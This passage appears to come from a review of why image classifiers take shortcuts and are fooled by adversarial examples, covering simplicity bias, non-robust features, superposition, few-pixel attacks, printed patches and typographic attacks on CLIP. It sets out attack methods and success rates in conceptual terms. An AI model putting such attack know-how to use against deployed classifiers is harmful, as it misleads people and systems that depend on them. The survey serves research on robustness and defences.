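MNIST-CIFAR is an extreme case, because the digit is much simpler than the photograph and always matches the label. Few features in ordinary photographs are so reliable. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) varied how often the digit matched the label, then fitted a new last layer to see what the earlier layers had learned. Whenever the digit did not always match the label, the earlier layers represented the photograph well. This agrees with the logistic example, in which exceptions preserve the learning signal. A network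 can therefore contain useful evidence that its last layer barely uses.

### Forcing the network to use the photograph

GoogLeNet could learn the photographs when they appeared alone, so the digit must have kept the networks from using them. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), tested what happens when the digit becomes harder to use. The thesis studies "spectral dynamics", or how the strongest directions in a network's weights develop during training. A standard calculation can split each layer's table of weights into directions ranked by strength. In the first layer, a direction is a pattern of pixels to which the layer responds.

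Yunis trained a small network with four layers in repeated rounds:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Save the three strongest directions in every layer except the last.
3. Reset the weights and train again on the same pictures, removing from each step any part that lies along a saved direction.
4. Save three more directions and repeat.

If G is the planned change to a layer's weights and the columns of V are the saved directions, step 3 replaces G with

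G′ = G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves G unchanged when nothing is blocked.

Yunis tested which half of each picture the network used by replacing one half of each test picture with a half from the other class and keeping the original label. After the first round, replacing the digits caused errors on nearly 100% of pictures, and replacing the photographs changed nothing. In later rounds, replacing the photographs caused errors on more than 70% of pictures, while replacing the digits caused errors on less than 50%.

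These findings are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues. In both experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way relied on the digit, and the photograph gained influence only after Yunis had blocked the directions that earlier networks used. This took several rounds, with the first producing plain digit detectors and the middle ones relying on finer and finer details of the digit. Errors on unaltered test pictures also rose from round to round, because the remaining features were harder to use.

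An output test could miss information that a network contains but does not use. Yunis therefore trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to distinguish cars from trucks using only the signals in the middle layers. The probe was right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the probe was almost as powerful as the network.

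In the study of last-layer retraining, a network trained only on digits still reached 61.4% accuracy on cars and trucks once it had a new last layer. The networks and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 65.1% figure is only weak evidence that the early networks had learned much about the photographs.

However, a network trained with a shortcut can still retain some broad information about other features. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) paired photographs of animals and vehicles with digits that perfectly predicted the class. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, well below the 87.8% reached by a network trained without the shortcut. But the network trained with the shortcut could distinguish vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time.

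The bias also depends on how engineers build the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies to its input. With the usual function, a network trained on pictures that each joined a digit to a photograph did no better than chance on the photographs. With specially optimised functions, training could favour either the digit or the photograph.

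Changing the optimiser has given less clear results. *To Use or not to Use Muon* explains that an idealised version of Muon, a recent optimiser, learns strong and weak components at the same speed, at least in networks without non-linear steps. But in Yunis's experiment, a network trained with Muon still ignored the photographs. Blocking directions also did not work well in larger networks. Groups of ResNet-18 networks trained with blocked directions scored 30.4% on a test of how well features transfer to new pictures, compared with 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

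### How much data a complex feature needs

Gradient starvation explains how a simple feature can block a complex one, but not when a network will switch between them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the amount of training data decides this. They treat learning as a problem of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, a model and the corrections needed where the model predicts badly:

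total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N the number of training examples, and D the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A complex model has a high L but may have a low D. It becomes the cheaper choice when N exceeds

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

Suppose the task is to classify coloured digits. A model based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.5 extra bits to encode each label. A model based on shape takes 1,100 bits to describe and uses 0.1 extra bits per label, so it needs fewer bits in total above 1,000 / 0.4, or 2,500, examples. A third model memorises watermarks that reveal where each picture came from. It takes 6,100 bits to describe and uses no extra bits per label, so it needs fewer bits than the shape model above 5,000 / 0.1, or 50,000, examples. Between 2,500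 and 50,000 examples, the shape model needs the fewest bits.

This predicts that more data should first stop a network relying on a crude shortcut, but still more data can make it rely on a complex cue that fails elsewhere. If the simple feature predicts the label perfectly, as in MNIST-CIFAR, D is already zero, so no amount of data will favour a more complex feature.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on pictures similar to those in the example. The task was to decide whether a digit was less than or greater than five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue, while a watermark along the right edge was reliable but complex. The researchers could make either cue less reliable by adding noise, and the watermark more complex by using more patterns.

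They measured L by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicted the label. At each size, they recorded how much worse the network predicted new labels than the fully trained one did, and they added up these differences. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

They then trained new networks with the competing features present and noted when each network's main feature changed. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Noise in the colour made networks switch to shape earlier, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

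The account is partly circular, because it measures simplicity by how quickly the same kind of network learns a feature. The test is still informative, because it predicts what happens when features compete from measurements of each feature alone. But the theory assumes that every candidate model uses a separate set of features. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually involve many partly predictive features, which a network may blend.

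### When the bias helps and when it produces shortcuts

A preference for simple features often helps a network classify new examples. If the strongest features in the training data remain reliable on new data, ignoring the weaker ones may prevent overfitting (learning accidents of the training set). Pezeshki and colleagues suggest this as one reason very large networks work so well. The watermark experiment shows a related benefit. Because the watermarks were hard to memorise, the networks relied on the shape of the digit until the training set became large.

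The same preference causes harm when the simple feature predicts the label only in the training data, a problem called shortcut learning. Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can answer perfectly by finding the arrow, so it has no reason to learn chess. They think the fault is that the network fails to learn chess, not that it learns the arrows.

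A misleading feature is not always harmful, however. The harm depends on how easy the feature is to learn compared with the intended one. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) joined pairs of pictures so that one half held the feature the network was meant to learn and the other held a shortcut that matched the label perfectly. When the shortcut was harder to learn than the intended feature, blanking out the shortcut left accuracy above 98%. When the shortcut was easier, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

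The bias can even reduce accuracy on data of the same kind as the training set. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature that could classify 95% of examples correctly and 49 banded features that could each classify all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. They fitted up to 99.9% of the training examples, apparently by memorising the exceptions. Exceptions to a simple feature therefore do not always lead a network to learn another feature.

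The compression account offers a possible reason. The simple feature leaves the labels of a tenth of the 40,000 training examples undecided, and each of those labels takes one bit to encode, or about 4,000 bits in total. A more complex model would shorten the overall description only if describing it took fewer than 4,000 extra bits. With a larger training set, the network might have switched to the more complex model.

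Networks also rely on a few features when they learn from real pictures of textures. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) separated images of materials such as textiles into low-frequency components, which capture broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency components, which capture fine detail. Networks learned from a few low-frequency components even though the many high-frequency ones predicted the class better. When the training pictures lacked the low-frequency components, the networks learned from the fine detail instead.

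## The rival view: many faint or overlapping features

When Shah and colleagues fooled a network that had learned to read only the digit, almost all of the alteration fell on the digit. In adversarial examples made from ordinary photographs, the alteration usually covers the whole picture like faint noise and changes each pixel by only a few steps out of 255. A person still sees a dog, but the network outputs "aeroplane". If the network depended mainly on a few recognisable features, this noise should have little effect, because it leaves those features in place.

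The noise may work because it reverses many faint patterns at once (non-robust features) or because features overlap inside the network (superposition).

### How faint patterns outweigh a strong one

Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" when its score is positive, and computes the score from one strong feature and 400 faint ones. In a picture of a dog, the strong feature has a value of 1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2. Each faint feature has a value of 0.02 and a weight of 0.5, so together they contribute 400 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 4, which brings the score to 6.

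If every feature is lowered by 0.04, the strong feature still contributes 1.92, but each faint one changes from 0.02 to −0.02, so together they contribute −4. The score falls to −2.08 and the classifier no longer outputs "dog". Yet the strong feature was sufficient before the change, since masking the faint ones would have left a score of 2. So evidence that a small part of a picture is enough to classify it is compatible with the view that faint patterns make the network vulnerable.

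Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea its standard form. They treat a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over all inputs. A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after the worst alteration δ from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes of at most eight steps per pixel:

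E[min over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, but its worst-case average is below zero. For example, a feature that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 80% of pictures has an average of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If no permitted alteration can change its sign, its worst-case average is also 0.6 and it is robust. If a permitted alteration can give it the wrong sign in every picture, its worst-case average is −1.

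Ordinary training favors features that help predict the label, whether or not they are robust. It therefore doesn't favor a dog's ears over a pattern invisible to people if both predict "dog" equally well. This can be consistent with simplicity bias, because a pattern that people can't see may still be simple for a network.

### Learning from pictures with the "wrong" labels

Ilyas and colleagues needed to show that the faint patterns carry real information about the classes. They designed an experiment in which a network could learn the classes only from the alterations:

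1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a new class for every training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, every dog becomes the next class on the list).
3. Alter each picture slightly so that the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the altered picture with the new class. To a person, it now looks mislabelled.
5. Train a second network on these pictures only, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

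If the alterations were meaningless noise, the second network should do no better than chance. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

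The last row is more striking. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of the training pictures also predicts their labels, so a network that learned from visible dogs would label every dog in the test set as the next class. Accuracy well above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10 means that the network learned from the faint patterns even though visible features were available. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random classes and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

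The result also suggests why alterations made to fool one network can fool another. Networks trained on similar data may learn similar non-robust features, so an alteration that reverses those features in one network would also reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by alterations made for the original network.

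Non-robust features also occur outside everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) argues that they can mislead a network even when nobody has altered the image, and identifies a set of ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

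A weakness of the random-class version is that altering an image towards "dog" might add a faint trace of a visible, robust feature, such as a dog-like outline. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. This explanation is less plausible under the fixed rule, where the visible content strongly favours the wrong answer.

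Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by building alterations that fool one network and contain no useful feature. The method searches for an alteration that changes the target network's output while ten other networks of the same design still give the right answer. Ordinary alterations of up to eight steps per pixel fooled the target 99.6% of the time and transferred to a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred only 0.8% of the time.

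Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on ordinary alterations classified 23.7% of normal test pictures correctly and gave 40.4% the shifted label, so visible content influenced it more than the faint patterns did. A network trained on the special alterations had learned the visible content instead of the faint patterns. It classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label. When the ordinary alterations were limited by their total size instead of their size per pixel, the network classified 33.2% correctly and gave 27.3% the shifted label, so the faint patterns had slightly more influence. How much a network learns from non-robust features therefore depends on the kind of alteration.

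Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no non-robust features. The task was to tell all-black squares from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples misclassified almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

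In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, as their account predicts if transfer depends on shared features.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They checked how far each successful alteration moved the average output of four other networks with the same design and training data, then divided that distance by the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the alteration exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which they call a bug. A value near 1 means that it moves the other networks' output about as far as a change of class would.

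When CIFAR-10 images were altered by at most one step per pixel, 64.3% of the successful alterations scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at three steps, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight. Standard attacks therefore use mostly shared features once the alteration is large enough, although the measure assumes that anything the networks share is a feature of the data. Bugs are also more fragile, since small random crops, rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of the deliberately non-transferring examples to the correct class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary ones. Because bugs are fragile and don't transfer, they would be of little use to an impostor facing a private system.

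### Are non-robust features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help a network trained with labels, but doubt that these features capture anything general about the pictures. They trained networks on versions of a standard data set that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods that need no labels: matching different views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary pictures.

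On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 with ordinary training but only 0.074 with the view-matching method. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

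This limits the claim but does not refute it, because a pattern that works only for networks trained with labels is still a weakness of those networks, including face networks trained to classify people.

Li and colleagues' more serious criticism concerns a training set that Ilyas and colleagues built to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that removing non-robust features from the data would remove the vulnerability. Li and colleagues tested such classifiers with a stronger set of attacks, allowing changes of four steps per pixel, and accuracy was only about 3.5%.

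Crawford and colleagues found the same gap. With changes of up to three steps, a network trained on the filtered pictures was 42.2% accurate, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At eight steps, the accuracy of the network trained on filtered pictures fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network still reached 61.6%. They attribute this to the network building new non-robust features out of the robust ones. If so, filtering a data set cannot permanently remove non-robust features, because they depend partly on how a network processes its input.

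### Two directions in a plane

Non-robust features are patterns in the input, while superposition concerns how a network stores the features it has computed. A layer with two units can represent any signal as a point in a plane, and a feature as a direction in that plane. The network computes a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the signal and the feature's direction, which is the numerator of the cosine formula.

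Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, so neither feature affects the reading for the other. If B is fully active and A is absent, the signal is (0, 1), and the reading for A is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1, or 0.

Now turn B to the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length but leans towards A. If only B is active, the signal is (0.6, 0.8) and the reading for A is 0.6. Activating B has raised A, although nothing in the picture resembles A. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a network that stores a third feature there has to accept some overlap. In general, the reading for feature j is

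reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, v is a feature's direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is called interference.

Interference does little harm on ordinary pictures, because few features are active at once and the network can learn to ignore weak readings. But an attacker can combine many weak contributions. If 50 features each overlap with A by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.01 per feature to the reading of A, or 0.5 in total. The 50 features may have nothing else in common, which would explain why the alteration looks like noise.

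Overlap is hard to avoid in practice. ResNet-18 uses a final layer of 512 numbers to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Face networks often use embeddings of the same length and train on photographs of far more than 512 people.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. It left open how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

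### Does overlap cause the vulnerability?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes vulnerability by varying it in a toy network trained to reconstruct 100 features after compressing them into 20 units. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, so the network can store more of them. The researchers could therefore increase superposition by making features rarer. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features settled into pairs that point in opposite directions.

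In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per unit, and average interference was about twice as high in non-robust toy networks as in robust ones. In toy networks, then, superposition and robustness each affect the other.

The evidence from real networks runs in only one direction, from adversarial training to superposition. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a helper network trained to rebuild a layer's signals from a few entries in a long list of learned features. The autoencoder rebuilt the signals of the more robust networks more accurately, which probably means those networks had less superposition. In the last stage, adversarial examples made with many small steps activated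 2.8 times as many of these features as clean pictures did (351 against 126). Examples made in a single step activated hardly more than clean pictures.

These results fit the theory, but the decisive test would be to reduce superposition in a real network and see whether it becomes more robust. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, and they acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found cases that contradict the simple version of the theory. They estimate the number of features in a layer from how evenly a sparse autoencoder spreads its activity, then divide by the number of units. A two-unit layer that uses four features equally would score 2. Across several small networks and ResNet-18, adversarial training sometimes raised this score while making the network more robust. The score rose when the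 task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and fell with harder tasks or smaller networks. A network can therefore become more robust without storing fewer features, although the arrangement of those features might still matter.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects overlap with non-robust features. In a toy network with 30 strong and 70 faint features, adversarial training made the network discard exactly the 70 faint ones, which left fewer features to overlap. This is not surprising, because the strong features were 30 times as strong as the faint ones. The result shows how the faint-feature and overlap explanations could fit together, but it doesn't show that they do in an image classifier.

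### Predicting an attack from the arrangement of features

If interference causes the errors, the angles between features should determine which alteration works best. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in 2025, derive that alteration for a simple network. The network compresses its input into a narrow layer with a table of weights W, then scores each class c by comparing the result with a direction w_c. The alteration δ that most favours class k over class j is

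δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The attack changes each input according to how closely its direction in the narrow layer lines up with the route from class j to class k. For example, if class 1 is at (1, 0) in a plane and class 2 is at (0, 1), the route from class 1 to class 2 is (−1, 1). If a third class lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with the route is 0, and the best attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 is instead at (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is about −1.41, and the best attack strongly reduces the evidence for class 3, even though it is neither the true class nor the target.

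Stevinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data, using a standard attack to find alterations without the formula. They compared the direction of each alteration with the predicted one, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random alterations scored 0.

The arrangement also determined how often attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% did. A stronger pattern of correlations forced almost the same arrangement on every network, and 98% of attacks transferred. In this account, for attacks to transfer, two networks need to share the arrangement of their features as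 well as the features themselves.

When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network could keep all classes at right angles to one another. In this case, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful adversarial example in 1,000 attempts at any size of alteration they tried. Every alteration that changed the output also changed the correct answer.

Image classifiers behaved differently. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers, just before the ten CIFAR-10 class scores, and varied its width. The table shows the average overlap between classes, how well that overlap predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the true and target ones, and the accuracy on clean and altered pictures.

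| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Correlation with side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlap predicts the shape of the attacks well in a narrow layer. But cutting the overlap to a fifth raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues take the flat last column as a sign that low capacity is not what makes the networks vulnerable. It also means that separating the classes in the last layer is not enough to protect an image classifier. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, or the attacks may exploit another weakness. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

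### Where the explanations disagree

If reliance on a few features were the whole explanation, the most effective alterations should concentrate on those features, and training a network to use more features should make it safer. The non-robust account predicts that an alteration can succeed while leaving every recognisable feature intact, and that a new network can learn the classes from the alterations alone. The relabelling experiment confirmed the second prediction. The account also implies that using more features could make a network more vulnerable if the additional ones are faint.

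Superposition leads to a more specific prediction, that an attack will disturb unrelated classes in a pattern that can be worked out in advance from the angles between features. Neither simplicity bias nor the existence of non-robust features gives a reason to expect that pattern. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment, because the alterations would contain overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves. That experiment therefore cannot distinguish faint features from overlapping ones.

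The explanations also differ on whether making features more separate should help. It should if interference is the cause. If non-robust features are the cause, separation alone should not be enough, because a small alteration can reverse a faint feature even when it has its own direction. Separation also would not help a network that relies on one feature, since an attacker could still change that feature. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the very high dimensionality of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class, and argues that this dimensionality has to be reduced.

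So far, separating features has clearly worked only in toy networks. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that networks whose units each respond to a single concept do better on several robustness tests, but these include learning from few examples, which is a different problem from resisting an attacker.

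## Changing features to change the predicted class

If a classifier relies on a few features, changing those features alone should change its output. Researchers have changed classifiers' outputs with a few dozen pixels, objects pasted into photographs, and single written words. These results don't explain why the edits work, because an edit can also succeed against a network that uses several features, as in the saddled zebra example. Finding the cause requires comparing networks that differ in what they rely on.

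### A few pixels out of thousands

The edits that mean least to a person are changes to scattered pixels. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker knew the network's design and weights but not its training data, and could choose which picture to alter and which wrong digit the network should output. The method calculated how strongly each class's output would respond to each pixel, then changed the pixels that most favoured the chosen digit. It succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784, and people could still read the original digit.

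A pen stroke on a blank background is easy to attack because 32 pixels make up a noticeable part of it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports attacks on photographs, in which an attacker with full knowledge of the network can change a fixed number of pixels to any colour. Changing 50 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.1% of the picture, cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 3.3%. On the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, changing ten of 1,024 pixels cut a standard network's accuracy to 0.1%. For comparison, Carter and colleagues found that about 25 pixels were enough for a network to classify such a picture confidently.

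The attacks on photographs count as evasion because they only had to produce any wrong class, while those of Papernot and colleagues count as impersonation because they produced a chosen one. In both cases, the small number of changed pixels is weaker evidence about features than it seems. Each pixel feeds into many features in later layers, so changing 50 pixels may disturb many of them.

### Patches and pasted objects

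In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for edits that a person could describe in words. They adjusted the internal signals of an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, until it produced a patch that made a ResNet-50 output a class they had chosen. This required full access to the ResNet-50's weights. The patch covered a sixteenth of the picture and had to work on many photographs and in any position, so it couldn't depend on the exact pixels around it.

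A patch could pass this test trivially by showing the target class itself, so Casper and colleagues also trained patches to look realistic and to resemble something other than that class. But shrunken photographs of the target class, when used as patches, gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%.

The researchers compared seven ways of making patches, counting only patches that the network did not label as the target class when shown alone. The least effective way was to set the pixels directly, without the generator or any conditions on realism and resemblance, so recognisable content did not make the attack weaker.

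Some patches also worked when printed. Casper and colleagues made 100 more, printed the ten that had worked best on screen, and photographed each beside nine everyday objects in turn, such as a banana and a backpack. The network assigned the target class an average probability of 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some combinations worked well and others barely worked.

A patch may look like a recognisable object but work through a faint pattern hidden in it. To rule this out, Casper and colleagues used the patches to predict which natural objects would fool the network. Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network labelled the original picture "bee" with 55% probability and the new one "fly" with 97% probability. Nobody had adjusted the traffic light's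 pixels to fool the network, so the coloured circles themselves probably caused the change.

Patches that made the network classify traffic lights as flies looked different from those that made it classify bees as flies. This suggests that coloured circles favour "fly" mainly when the picture also contains features of a bee, and that the traffic light did not work by looking like a fly. Whether a feature is decisive can depend on what else is in the picture.

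These copy/paste attacks prove that such combinations exist, but not that they are common. For most pairs of classes, the researchers tested up to ten natural objects on 50 photographs and showed the six in which the target class gained most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

### Words that override objects

CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, is a clear example of how one recognisable feature can override another. It classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a cat", and choosing the closest. CLIP also learned in training to read writing in pictures, so an attacker can mislead it by adding the name of a wrong class to the picture. This is called a typographic attack. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat that CLIP labels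 a goose because the word "Goose" is written across the picture.

This is a simple form of impersonation. The word names the class the attacker wants, the cat remains fully visible, and the attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights. But the attack does not always work. Across five versions of CLIP, average accuracy was 81.5% on ordinary photographs and between 45.6% and 57.7% on four collections of pictures with misleading words. The collections show different objects, so the drop is only a rough measure of the attack's effect.

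Liu and colleagues then tested whether a small part of the network was responsible. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, units that pass information between patches of the picture. The researchers broke down each late head's output into a long list of features and used two scores to find the heads that read words:

- The clarity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature look to CLIP. A feature for Siamese cats responds to pictures that resemble one another, while a feature for a written word responds to pictures that may share nothing but the writing.
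- The text attribution score measures how much a feature's activity depends on the patches that contain writing. To calculate it, the researchers added text to pictures at known places.

The two scores mostly picked out the same heads in the late layers. Liu and colleagues then stopped the selected heads from passing on information from the picture's patches. The table shows how accurately the five versions of CLIP named the object, on average.

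| Heads suppressed | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by text attribution, only when unusually active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

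The largest gain for a single version and collection was 46.9 percentage points. Performance on ordinary pictures fell by an average of one point or less, although the largest version of CLIP lost up to 2.9 points. Suppressing a head only when it was unusually active reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

This is stronger evidence about the cause than a successful attack alone. Once the word signal was weaker, the network often named the object correctly, so the evidence for the object must have been present all along but outweighed by the word.

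### Editing a feature inside the network

Editing a picture usually changes several properties at once. Inserting a traffic light, for example, adds colour, circles and a metal box, and any of these might change the predicted class. Researchers can isolate a feature more precisely by changing the network's internal signal for it. They find that signal with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Gorton and Lewis used to study superposition.

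Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe the method in six steps:

1. Use the autoencoder to convert the layer's signal into a list of feature strengths, and rebuild the signal from them.
2. Record the rebuilding error, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce.
3. Change the strength of one feature.
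4. Rebuild the signal from the changed list.
5. Add the rebuilding error back.
6. Pass the result through the rest of the network and compare the output with the original.

Step 5 ensures that the autoencoder's own mistakes don't affect the comparison. Together, the steps reduce to

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

where x is the original signal, z and z′ are the feature's old and new strengths, and d is its direction. For example, suppose that the signal is (2, 1), the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its strength is 1.5. Setting the strength to zero subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.9, 1.2), and leaves (1.1, −0.2).

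*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses the same principle but, to disturb the rest of the picture less, edits only the patches where the feature is strongest, which together account for at least 80% of its total activity. The method can also push a feature's strength below zero, which ordinary pictures may never do.

Stevens and colleagues found that editing features for a bird's markings changed the species that a network predicted. In a network that labels every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without changing the other labels. These are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how many features have this effect.

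### How many features can steer the output

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured this in a version of CLIP. They compared each picture with a list of 5,000 words, turned up one feature in every patch, and recorded how the probabilities of the words changed. For a feature f, the steerability score is

S_f = Σ average[(P′_w − P_w)²]

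where P_w and P′_w are the probabilities of word w before and after the edit. The average covers all the pictures and the sum covers all the words. If an edit moves all the probability evenly onto n words that had almost none before, the score is about 1/n. A feature that makes every picture a dragon scores almost 1, and one that spreads the probability evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1. In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features typically passed. A sample of 12,000 features from one late layer contained 1,322 steerable ones, about 100 of which could move all the probability onto a single word. Steering the autoencoder's features in that layer gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the network's own units.

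These figures are for a setting so high that the researchers found raising it further had no more effect. They acknowledge that such strong edits may push the network's signals outside their normal range. Forcing one feature to this level can therefore determine the output even if the feature contributes little to ordinary classifications. An attacker who can change only the picture would also have to find one that activates the feature this strongly.

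Suppressing features is a better test of what the network normally uses. Joseph and colleagues identified 495 of the autoencoder's 49,152 features that responded to writing, which is only 1% of them but still hundreds for something so specific. When they switched these features off, accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading words rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points.

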